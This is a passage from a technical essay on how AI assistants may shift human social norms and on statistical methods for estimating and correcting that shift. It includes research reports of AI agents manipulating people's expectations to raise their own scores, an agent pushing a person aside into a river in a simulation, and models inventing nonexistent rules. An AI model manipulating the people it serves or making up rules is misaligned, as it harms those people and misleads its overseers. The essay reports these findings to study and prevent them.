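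Let b be the bias of the other exchanges, and let v₁ and v₂ be the squared standard errors of the human-only average and the other average. The best share for the human-only exchanges is then (b² + v₂)/(b² + v₂ + v₁). The developer can calculate v₁ and v₂ from the log but has to estimate b, perhaps from the assistants' own records of how early they reply.

### The best weight against chance errors

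That calculation covers a single update, but in a training loop, an error made in one round can carry over into later ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* derives the best constant weight for a learner that receives a fresh batch of human data in every round and mixes it with output from its previous version.

The simplest case is a learner estimating an average. Each round brings n human observations and n model outputs. The human observations vary around the true value with variance σ², so their average has an error variance of σ²/n. The model outputs vary just as much, but around the learner's previous estimate. Their average therefore has two sources of error, the same σ²/n and whatever error V the previous estimate had. If the human average has a share w of the weight, the new error variance is

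V′ = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²(V + σ²/n).

After many rounds V stops changing. Setting V′ = V and solving gives

V = (σ²/n) × (w² + (1 − w)²) / (1 − (1 − w)²).

The fraction is smallest where w² + w − 1 = 0, which gives w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. At that weight the fraction also equals 0.618, so the learner's long-run error variance is 38% lower than if it used only the latest human batch. The model outputs help because they retain some information from earlier human batches, which this learner no longer has. This can happen when privacy rules force a company to delete old records. A company that keeps its old human data has less to gain from using model outputs.

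When the amounts of human and model data differ, the best share of weight for the human data is (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, where k is the number of human observations per model output. With 500 human exchanges and 9,500 model outputs, this is 20%. Pooling everything gives the human data 5% and leaves about two and a half times as much error variance. The proof also shows that, for estimating an average, treating individual cases differently within each group can't do better, so the learner only needs to be able to tell the two groups apart.

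Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026) extended the analysis in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* to linear models with more coefficients than observations, which behave more like modern machine learning systems. When the model fits its training data exactly, the best human weight is again 0.618. They also studied ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. With this penalty, the best weight is at least one half in every setting they could solve, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. The penalty shrinks coefficients toward zero, and training a model on its own output shrinks them further each round, so human data have to correct an error that is always in the same direction.

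The rule of one half applies when each case has both a human answer and a model answer, so it doesn't contradict the 20% above. Garg and colleagues found two situations in which mixing doesn't help in this way. If no fresh human answers arrive after the first batch, the best weight on the human data is 1, and adding model output only does harm. If fresh human answers cover only some of the cases and the developer pools all the data, collapse is unavoidable under some conditions. The second situation is a risk for an office whose human-only exchanges are all about routine questions, because its sensitive exchanges would depend on model output alone.

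### What the theorems leave out

The main results treat the model's output as noisy but centered on the learner's current estimate. The ridge penalty is an exception, but it is a fault of the fitting method and not of the agent's conduct. The assistants in the reply-time example reply d = 2 hours sooner than the learner's estimate, every time. If people ignore them, the earlier formula for the learner's final estimate still applies, with the human share of the weight w in place of 1 − p:

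m = h − d(1 − w)/w.

At w = 0.618, the learner ends up 1.24 hours below the human norm, even though nobody in the office has changed their mind. More data would not help, because averaging removes noise but not bias. With 19 model outputs for each human exchange, the supposedly optimal share of 20% would leave the learner 7.8 hours too low.

Counting both kinds of error changes the answer a lot. With 500 human and 500 assistant replies per round and the same standard deviation of 12 hours, total squared error is smallest when human data get about 95% of the weight. The next table shows the effect of different weights in the original office, where people send 60 of every 100 messages.

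| Human share of the weight | Weight of a human message if an AI message counts as 1 | Lasting error if people ignore the assistants (hours) | Drift per round if people follow them, a = 0.1 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| 60% (no weighting) | 1 | 1.33 | 0.31 |
| 61.8% | 1.08 | 1.24 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 12.7 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 100% (deletion) | AI messages count as 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

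Neither one half nor 61.8% is a safe default for the share of weight a norm learner gives to human messages. In the office, a share of one half would give those messages less influence than they have without weighting, and a share of 61.8% would change almost nothing.

The last column also shows the limit of the approach. Both weighting results, like Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, assume that fresh human data come from an unchanging source. In the office, that source shifts, so even a learner that ignores AI messages entirely follows people down by 0.20 hours a round, the same limit a perfect filter reaches.

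### Correcting for the agent's part in producing the data

Weights can also correct for how a case entered the data. An agent's decisions affect which human behavior it sees, and that behavior may not be typical. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed this problem in software that sends officers to the districts where past records show the most crime.

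They model the software as an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two districts. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn, which makes future visits to that district more likely. If one district has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the urn fills until practically every draw sends the officer to the second district. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, and its odds depend only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start.

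The correction is to discard records in proportion to the attention a district gets. If the officer goes to district A 90% of the time, the software should drop 90% of the crimes discovered there, and only 10% of those discovered in district B. The probability of adding a ball for A is then

(chance of visiting A) × (crime rate in A) × (chance of visiting B),

and for B it is the same product with the crime rate in B. The two chances cancel out, and the balls accumulate in proportion to the crime rates. Instead of dropping records, the developer can keep them all and weight each by one divided by the probability of the visit that produced it. Survey statisticians have long used this method, known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, for samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others.

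Ensign and colleagues tested the correction in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. Based on the true crime rates, officers should have gone to the busier of two districts 56.7% of the time. The uncorrected urn eventually sent them there every time, while the corrected one settled near that figure. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where officers go, weakened the runaway effect but didn't remove it.

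In the office, the assistants affect which exchanges remain human-only. Suppose half of 1,000 messages are urgent. People expect an answer to these within 12 hours and to the rest within 36, so the average is 24 hours. The assistants step in on 80% of the urgent messages and 20% of the others. That leaves 100 urgent and 400 other human-only exchanges, with an average of 31.2 hours. Multiplying the weight of all 500 by ten would give more influence to an average that is 7.2 hours too high.

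Dividing each exchange's weight by the chance that it stayed human-only corrects the average. Each urgent exchange counts as 1/0.2 = 5 and each of the others as 1/0.8 = 1.25. Both groups then have a total weight of 500, and the average is 24 hours again. The effective sample size falls from 500 to 320. The learner doesn't need data on which messages were urgent, provided the assistants' software recorded the probability of stepping in when it made each decision.

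The probability that an assistant handles a message must never reach 100%. If the assistants take over every urgent message, there are no human-only urgent exchanges to count more heavily. The developer can prevent this by having the assistants leave a random 5% of messages alone, each of which then counts as 20. Such heavy weights make the estimates less precise, but without these exchanges there would be no evidence about the messages that assistants handle most.

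Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at its true rate, and they warn that their solution may fail otherwise. The office must similarly assume that people who answer without AI reveal what they would have expected if AI had not influenced them. Exposure weights restore the right mixture of messages but cannot undo a change in the people who write those messages.

### Weighting people by their reliability

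If most people have changed, agreement among them is poor evidence about the earlier or the counterfactual norm. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, examine a related problem, in which most of the people rating an agent are biased. They assume each rating is the sum of a true value, the rater's bias and random noise. An agent that learns to score well on these ratings keeps choosing what the raters favor, so the loss in true value grows with every step.

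Their method, called Epistemic Source Alignment, gives every rater a weight and adjusts it through occasional spot checks.

1. All raters start with equal weights.
2. At random moments, the agent looks up what the authors call an axiom, a fact or safety limit that it can verify without asking anyone.
3. The agent multiplies each rater's weight by exp(−η × error), where the error is the distance between the rating and the axiom's value, and η sets how fast trust changes. It then rescales the weights to add up to one.
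4. The agent learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

Suppose eight of ten raters are biased, and on each check they are one point further from the axiom than the other two. With η = 0.5, the biased raters' combined share of the weight falls from 80% to 17% after six checks.

In one simulation, the agent moves around a grid with a valuable goal, dangerous lava and a worthless square that 80% of the raters praise. Agents that used the average or median rating headed for the worthless square. The new method identified the biased raters because they also understated the lava's danger, and the agent then learned the correct route. In another simulation, Ghasemi and Crowley varied the share of biased raters. A standard method that scores raters by how well they agree with one another worked well at 20% but failed once the share passed half. Epistemic Source Alignment kept working until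 every rater was biased, at which point it treated them all as unreliable and acted at random.

The method checks raters against fixed axioms, which Ghasemi and Crowley define as true whatever people think. Their guarantee against raters who adapt their bias holds only if the axiom matches the true value on average. A social norm has no true value independent of what people think, because it consists of their expectations. If the office used its stored answer of 24 hours as the axiom, colleagues who sincerely decided that 26 hours would be fairer would lose influence just as flatterers do. Ghasemi and Crowley name their reliance on fixed, hand-designed axioms as the main limitation.

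Two further conditions matter for norms. The lava check worked because the raters who were wrong about the lava were also wrong about the worthless square. But someone can be entirely reliable about the privacy of messages and still have picked up the assistants' sense of time, which a check on privacy wouldn't reveal. The guarantee also covers only biases larger than twice the check's typical error. If the office's check is accurate to within about an hour, a two-hour bias like the assistants' isn't covered.

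Reliability weights therefore work best for rules with a firm outside standard, such as a legal limit on who may read personal data. For reply times, it makes more sense to measure how much each person's work has been exposed to AI assistants than to judge the person's honesty.

### Whether agents use the evidence

All these methods assume that the learner responds to evidence in proportion to its weight. A weighted average does so by construction, but it is far less certain that a language model will when it reads about people's conduct and draws its own conclusions.

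*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models work out an unfamiliar norm. A newcomer enters a simulated café where several other agents are following a rule that nobody has told the newcomer about. Some of the 50 rules restrict where agents may go or when they may move, and others govern how they queue or share seats. The rules are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model can't rely on norms it already knows. Agents can break a rule, but a red X then appears on the offender for everyone to see.

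The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, pursuing its own tasks and writing down its belief about the rule. The researchers then freeze that belief and give the newcomer new tasks in which the shortest route would break the rule. It succeeds at a task only if it finishes without any violations.

| Who or what acted | Joint success in the familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
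| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human run on each of 25 rules | 88.0% |

The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but a typical person may have done much worse. Fifty people tried two rules each, or about four attempts per rule, and the researchers counted only the best. Comparing the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol is fairer. Its success more than doubled when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not working out the rule, and few from being unable to follow it. Claude Opus 5 likewise completed nearly all its tasks and did almost as well in unfamiliar layouts (51.3%).

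The most important finding for weighting is that the models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent penalized, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this imagined rule 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after it was penalized for a move of its own. By contrast, most of the human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on that and on their own mistakes.

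The models also added rules that didn't exist. Another language model judged that 43% of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs had no basis in the true norm. Human raters mostly agreed with that model when it scored the beliefs for accuracy, a related task. In the simulated orchard, a very different kind of learner acquired similar superfluous rules.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the rule. This raised its success rate on rules it had not seen in training from zero to 13.7%, but its beliefs still barely responded to what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more.

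In most human-only interactions, people comply while the assistant watches, and these models neglected that kind of evidence. Showing a model ten copies of an exchange, or telling it that the exchange is important, may therefore have much less effect than a weight of 10 suggests. The result for the model that knew the rule points to a safer arrangement, in which a separate statistical program computes the weighted estimate, someone checks it, and the assistant receives the norm as a plain instruction, such as "colleagues may take 24 hours to answer a routine question".

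Giving more weight to human-only interactions would also discount some of the evidence the models used, such as people's direct feedback to assistants. If a colleague objects to an assistant's midnight message, for example, that exchange would get a low weight because it involves AI. But such objections are among the best evidence of how assistants should behave, so the developer should give them full weight in the separate record of norms for assistants.

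*NormGym* doesn't test drift. Its rules never change, every violation brings an immediate and visible penalty, and the other agents follow scripts, so the newcomer can't alter what the community expects. An office is harder because its rules can change, colleagues annoyed by a late reply may say nothing for weeks, and a newcomer can alter what people expect.

### Why human-only data are rarely free of AI

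Even when a label correctly marks an exchange as human-only, AI may have influenced the people in it. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier, people carried behavior over from a supposed bot to their next human partner. Both players in that second game were human and no AI advised them, so a provenance log would have classed the game as human-only. Giving such exchanges a weight of 10 strengthens this influence, because the learner treats them as its most trustworthy evidence.

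The people who still work without AI may also differ from everyone else. They may have jobs where confidentiality rules forbid assistants, or they may prefer to work slowly. Suppose a tenth of the staff never use an assistant and expect a reply within 30 hours, while the others expect one within 23.3, for an average of 24. If everyone supplies the same number of exchanges and the learner gives those from non-users ten times as much weight, its estimate is 26.8 hours, because it treats the habits of a minority as the norm before AI.

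Adjusting the weights so that each team has its proper share helps with differences between teams, but not with differences within a team. To check for those, the developer can compare how today's users and non-users behaved in the month before the assistants arrived, using messages from that month. If the non-users already took longer then, the developer can reduce their extra weight or subtract the old difference.

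People may also behave differently because they know that a system is learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. Participants who were told that their answers would train an AI to make proposals changed their choices to teach it fairness, even when they would never face the trained AI themselves. The change persisted when they later played again, knowing that they were no longer training an AI.

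This is a problem for a norm learner because the participants chose without AI assistance, yet their choices differed from what they would ordinarily have done. The choices may have been closer to what people think is right, which would make them useful evidence about normative expectations but poor evidence about usual behavior. The habit that remained afterward is another form of the indirect route, since collecting the data was enough to change people's conduct.

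High weights give people in the office a stronger reason to try to influence the learner through how they behave. Suppose a few colleagues want a slower norm, so they wait 48 hours instead of 24 to answer 50 messages by hand. In the log of 10,000 exchanges, this raises an unweighted estimate by 0.12 hours. If each human-only exchange has a weight of 10, it raises the estimate by 0.83 hours. The office should still announce how it uses people's messages, but it can limit how much weight any one person contributes in a month. It can also compare human-only reply times just before and just after the announcement. If they jump within a week, people are probably responding to the announcement, and the developer should leave those weeks out of the estimate.

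## Estimating what the norm would be without AI influence

Filtering and weighting can't undo a change in people themselves. To find out how far AI has moved a norm, a developer has to estimate the counterfactual norm, the one that would hold now if AI systems had not influenced people. (Whether the learner should follow that norm is a separate choice, which belongs in the written target.)

In the office with the new client, the norm would be 22 hours without AI influence. The developer sees only that it fell from 24 hours to 18, and doesn't know that the client caused two hours of that six-hour drop.

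Let z be the history of who in a group has used AI and for how long, and let hᵢ(z) be the reply time that person i would expect today after that history. The counterfactual norm is the average of hᵢ(0) over the group, where 0 is a history in which nobody used AI. The effect of AI is the difference between this average and the average under the actual history.

Nobody can observe hᵢ(0), because each person lives through only one history. Medical trials have the same problem, since no patient both takes a drug and goes without it, and they solve it by comparing groups. Comparing groups is harder for a norm because hᵢ depends on everyone's history, including that of colleagues whose assistants send person i quick replies.

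### Holdout groups and staggered rollouts

The most direct method is to compare teams that use assistants with a randomized holdout group that doesn't. The office draws lots to decide which teams get assistants, and asks everyone the same questions about reply times before the assistants are introduced and again six months later. If the teams with assistants go from 24 hours to 18 and the holdout teams go from 24 to 22, the assistants' estimated effect is a 4-hour reduction. The client affects both groups, so the 2-hour drop it causes cancels out.

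Randomly assigning whole teams instead of individuals limits contact between the two groups but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose each group has 50 people, and individual expectations have a standard deviation of 6 hours. If people's answers are independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 2.4 hours. If people work in teams of ten and a fifth of the variation lies between teams, the margin is about 4 hours, and the true effect can barely be distinguished from zero.

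Managers who want every team to have assistants can stagger the rollout and randomize the order. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison for the teams that have started. Once the last team starts, no team is left waiting, and comparing late teams with early ones can mislead a developer. Suppose team A starts in month 1 and team B in month 7, and each month is one round of the original example. In B's first six months, its norm falls by 1.70 hours, while A's norm, which is still drifting, falls by 1.87 hours. A developer who used A as the comparison would wrongly conclude that the assistants had lengthened B's norm by about ten minutes.

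### Spillover

Even a well-run experiment underestimates the effect if AI also influences the holdout group through other people (spillover). If the holdout teams absorb a quarter of the effect, they end up expecting a reply within 21 hours instead of 22, and the experiment measures a shift of 3 hours when the true shift is 4. In general, if unexposed people absorb a share s of the effect, the measured difference is 1 − s times the true one. Dividing the measured difference by 1 − s would correct the estimate, but a simple holdout experiment doesn't measure s.

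That share can also grow over time. Take the original example without the client, and add a small holdout group. In each round, its expectations move 5% of the way toward what everyone else expected in the round before. (The 5% is invented.)

| Round | True shift (hours) | Difference the experiment shows (hours) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 9% |
| 13 | 3.89 | 2.94 | 24% |
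| 20 | 6.07 | 3.94 | 35% |
| 50 | 15.45 | 5.75 | 63% |

The measured difference levels off at 6.25 hours because the holdout group's norm eventually falls as fast as everyone else's. A developer could easily mistake this leveling off for the end of the drift.

A company with many offices can measure spillover by varying how many people get assistants. It could randomly assign each office to give them to nobody, half the staff or everyone. It could then compare people without assistants in the half-and-half offices with people in the offices that got none. The only systematic difference between these two groups is whether their colleagues use assistants, so the gap between them is the spillover. But the design needs dozens of offices, and it misses influence from outside the company, such as a client's assistants.

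It isn't obvious how close the comparison group should be. Teams down the corridor deal with the same client, so comparing with them removes the two hours due to the client, but they are also the most influenced by colleagues with AI assistants. An office in another city is influenced less, but unless it also works for the client, comparing with it attributes all six hours to AI.

### ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment

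Developers can't randomize a whole society's exposure to AI, but some events change people's exposure without their choosing it, such as a product's release, a ban or an outage. When an event affects a whole group at once, researchers can use a synthetic control, a weighted average of unaffected cases that matches the affected case before the event. Suppose two offices without assistants expected replies within 30 and 20 hours. Weighting them by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 24 hours, which matches the office in the example. If the two offices later expect replies within 28 and 18 hours, the same weights give an estimate of 22 hours for the norm without AI influence. In practice, researchers choose weights that make the average follow the affected case over many months before the event.

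*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to words such as "delve", which ChatGPT used far more often than people did. It tested whether people had started to say these words in unscripted conversation, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text. A later revision covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier labeled as spontaneous. For each word, the researchers calculated the monthly share of episodes containing it. They built the synthetic control from words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and whose use had followed a similar trend to the target word's before ChatGPT's release.

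In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was just over 30% in education and business podcasts, where the evidence was weaker, and there was none in sports podcasts. Two checks suggest that ChatGPT caused the increase. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the comparison words, few showed a break as large as the one for "delve" (p = 0.01). When they tested 28 earlier, false release dates, the average trend of the words ChatGPT favors most stayed flat. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reports a rise in words of this kind in talks at machine learning conferences, though speakers often script such talks.

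Yakura's team also tested the effect on individuals in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so asking people whether AI had influenced them would have missed most of the effect.

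The rise in "delve" later reversed. In the last six months of data, ending in April 2026, the word was 15% less common than its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in a general sample. By then it was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Using the 2024 estimate to correct for AI influence on "delve" in 2026 would therefore have made the error worse. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than their synthetic controls.

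Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have changed the use of the comparison words, which is another form of spillover. They add that causes have become harder to separate since people began using models from many companies. They still conclude that human language can no longer serve as an anchor independent of AI. This is only indirect evidence about norms, because using "delve" doesn't show that anyone thinks people ought to use it.

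Results from natural experiments also depend on what researchers compare. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared forums whose questions a chatbot can answer with control forums. Posts in the first group rose by an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 3.4% fall to a rise of roughly 14%. Other studies of ChatGPT's release had reported falls, including 25% on the programming site Stack Overflow and 8.3% in Reddit advice forums. Differences between sites must explain some of the disagreement, but they can't easily explain why the two Reddit results differ.

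A ban can understate AI's effect if people get around it. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software developers, and notes that some people may have kept using it through virtual private networks. If a third of users did so, a true effect of 3 hours would look like 2. An outage is harder to get around, but it usually lasts only hours, which is too short for expectations formed over months to change much.

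### Experiments on social judgments

Laboratory experiments can come closer to measuring a norm than word counts can, but many compare one AI system with another. In the live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, described earlier, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to the non-flattering one, and half a point less willing to make amends. This is among the best evidence that AI can change a social judgment, but the comparison measures the effect of flattery and would not show whether the non-flattering model also changed people's views.

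*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how long such effects last. In its first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with a model, which argued from rules with one group and from consequences with the other. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas again alone. Right after the discussion, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow moral rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. This study had no group without AI either.

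Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that people's moral ratings didn't change after they talked to a neutral chatbot. When a persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of how immoral an act was fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people repeat them, which could also explain the drop. Teng's team report that further checks ruled this out, but they tested only 53 people.

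People who use a neutral chatbot may still be influenced by it, so their attitudes can't be assumed to show the norm without AI. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They found that several attitudes changed mainly with repeated exposure, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. Since every group used AI, the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from that of answering the same questions every day.

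*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) measured a norm in the strict sense, using an established method for finding which ways of dividing money people consider socially appropriate. Letting a language model make the decision did not change which division people found most appropriate. But the experiment compared human and AI decision-makers, not people with different amounts of exposure to AI. To measure AI's influence on a norm, researchers would need to use this method in an experiment that randomly assigns some people to use no AI.

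Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services. They didn't measure a norm, but they found that those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met people in person more often. The sample was unusual because the researchers screened 7,900 people and accepted only those willing to stop for $40 a week. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Of those who stayed in the two-week group, 19% did not fully comply.

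Zhao and colleagues expect such experiments to become more necessary as people who have never used AI become rare. But removing AI today doesn't show what a norm would have been if AI had never influenced it. In the reply-time example, people's expectations don't change when the assistants stop. If half the office gave up its assistants after round 20, then two weeks later both halves would still expect a reply within about 18 hours. The comparison would show almost no effect, even though the assistants had moved the norm by six hours.

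### Modeling how people change

A developer without a comparison group can build a model of how people change and run it without the AI. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for systems that choose which posts, videos or products people see. The natural shifts reward, one of the eight objectives discussed earlier, uses the same idea. The method has five steps.

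1. Collect logs of what the system showed each user and what the user chose. The experiments used 10,000 sequences of ten steps each.
2. Train a neural network to predict a user's next preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences, so the developer feeds the predictions into an assumed formula for how people choose and adjusts the network until the formula predicts the recorded choices well.
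3. Simulate a new recommender by predicting the user's preferences, showing a list, drawing a choice, adding it to the history and repeating.
4. Run the same simulation with a recommender that picks items at random. The changes in preferences under this recommender stand in for "natural shifts".
5. Train the new recommender with a penalty for moving people away from those natural shifts and from their initial preferences.

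To define the penalty, let uₜ be a user's preferences at step t and xₜ the item the user chooses, both written as lists of numbers. The engagement score is the product uₜ·xₜ, which is high when the item fits the preferences. If uₜⁿ denotes the preferences after natural shifts, the distance from them is the expected value of

Σ(uₜ·xₜ − uₜⁿ·xₜ).

The distance is large if people have come to like items they would not have liked had their preferences changed naturally. In practice, the penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three engagement scores for the same choices, calculated using the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

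The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table compares recommenders that had direct access to these users while being trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error toward a long-term score). It also shows how an evaluator that had learned only from logs scored the same recommenders.

| Preferences used to judge engagement | No penalty, true score | No penalty, learned evaluator | Penalty, true score | Penalty, learned evaluator |
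|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The penalty raised the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05, a large rise that is expected because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. Ordinary engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The results for the learned evaluator matter more for real products, where nobody can look up people's preferences. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it scored the unpenalized one at 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. Its score for natural preferences had the wrong sign (2.05 instead of −1.09), so it failed to show that users would have disliked their choices if their preferences had changed naturally.

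A rough model may still be good enough to train with. When Carroll and colleagues trained a penalized recommender entirely inside the learned model, its true summed score was 15.52, almost as high as with direct access. But every user was simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would gain by manipulating people. They say their results may not carry over to real users.

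With a random recommender, a machine also still selects what people see, just by a different rule. The office equivalent would be assistants that are equally likely to reply at any moment within 24 hours. They would take 12 hours on average and pull the norm down much faster than the real assistants, which start at 22 hours. Estimating the office's norm without AI requires a model of what happens when no assistant replies at all, but logs from an office full of assistants contain few such cases.

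For the original reply-time example, the developer could model human expectations as moving a fraction a of the way toward the assistants' conduct in each round. The developer knows when the assistants replied and can survey what people expected. The estimated shift is a times the gap between the two, summed over all rounds. If the estimate of a is wrong by 20%, so is the estimated shift. The true counterfactual norm in this version is 24 hours, so an error of up to 20% either way would put the estimate between 23.7 and 24.3 hours after 5 rounds, between 22.8 and 25.2 after 20, and between 20.9 and 27.1 after 50. These ranges also assume that a never changes, which may be wrong. People who at first copied the chatbot's word "delve" later used it less than before.

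### Removing the incentive to move the norm

Developers can also use a counterfactual during training to remove any incentive for the agent to influence people's expectations. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents such a method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to define a good state for. People's expectations about replies fit this description.

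```
assistant's reply time ───────────→ assistant's score
          │                                 ↑
          └───→ people's expectations ──────┘
```

The arrows show what influences what. An agent can have an incentive to control people's expectations if a path of arrows leads from its action through those expectations to its score. The assistants in the running example earn no score, so consider one that gets points when colleagues regard its replies as on time. Answering slowly this week loses it 2 points but gets colleagues used to waiting, which gains it 5 points next week. An assistant that maximizes its total score will therefore answer slowly.

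A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the score along the upper arrow. The designer picks a default action, here replying on time, and estimates what colleagues would expect next week if the assistant took that action. The training program then scores next week's replies against those expectations, regardless of what the assistant actually did. This removes the 5-point gain, so a slow reply is worth −2 and the assistant has no reason to choose it.

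The designer can estimate the default expectations by simulating how they would develop if the assistant behaved in a trusted way, by assuming a rule for how they change over time, or by keeping them fixed at today's value. Simulation is the most principled choice, but it needs a model of how people change. Even the cruder options remove the assistant's incentive to influence expectations, as long as the assumed expectations don't depend on what the assistant does. An error in the estimate therefore does less harm than it would if the learner used the estimated norm as its target.

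Experiments can't measure path-specific effects over more than one step. For example, whether a colleague's problem gets solved affects both the assistant's score and what the colleague will expect next time. To calculate the effect, the designer has to treat the problem as solved when working out the score, but use the outcome under the default action when working out the colleague's expectations. No real office can be in both states at once, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

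An agent without an incentive to move a norm can still move it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a simulation in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, and it did not make the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences, which is another reason not to treat a random recommender as equivalent to having no AI.

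A second simulation shows how an agent can later benefit from such a side effect. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if it occasionally moves at random and happens to push the person in, it then takes the short path, which is now clear. Similarly, assistants with no incentive to shorten the reply-time norm would still adapt to a shorter norm that they had caused by accident.

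The assistants in the running example have no such incentive, so a path-specific objective would not slow their drift. The designer has to change their behavior directly, by having them reply when people expect them to.

### Norms and periods for which an estimate is credible

Estimates become less reliable as AI use spreads, partly because holdout groups shrink. With the same standard deviation of 6 hours, 100 people who have never used an assistant give an average with a margin of error of 1.2 hours. If only 20 of them remain non-users three years later, the margin is 2.6 hours. Those 20 are also likely to be unusual, like the non-users discussed earlier. Spillover and the errors of any model will also have had three years to build up.

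| Norm and period | Available evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reply times, up to a year after a dated rollout | Randomized teams, surveyed before and after | A range for the size of the shift |
| Reply times, three years after the rollout | A small holdout group and a model | The direction of the shift and a wide range |
| Politeness across society since 2022 | Natural experiments on language | Changes in behavior, but not in what people think is right |
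| Condolences to a bereaved colleague | Very few cases | No useful estimate |
| How fast an AI assistant should reply | No history without AI | No meaningful counterfactual |

Estimates are most credible for a frequent, narrow norm in the months after a known starting date. The one-year limit in the table is a judgment, since none of the experiments above followed people for that long. For older or broader changes, the estimate depends mostly on assumptions about how people would have changed without AI, and a developer who reports it should state those assumptions alongside it.

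Even a credible estimate should be a range. Suppose the office's holdout experiment shows a difference of 3 hours, with a margin of error of 1 hour, and the developer thinks that between 0 and 40% of the effect spilled over to the holdout teams. The smallest plausible shift is 2 hours, with no spillover, and the largest is 4/0.6, or about 6.7 hours, with 40% spillover. Adding these to the current norm of 18 hours puts the counterfactual norm between 20 and about 25 hours. If the office has chosen that norm as its target, a reply after 19 hours is on time and one after 26 hours is late, wherever in the range the norm falls. A message that has waited 21 hours may or may not be overdue, so the assistant should ask its user before sending a reminder.

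## Asking people again at intervals

The range for the counterfactual norm in the last example started from a current norm of 18 hours. The surest way to learn that norm is to ask people. Re-elicitation means asking a sample of people again, at intervals, what they expect. People can then report that they have changed their minds, which a fixed reference set cannot record and a message log shows only indirectly. Re-elicitation doesn't reveal why they changed, and a carelessly run survey can show a change that never happened.

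### Questions that separate a norm from an opinion

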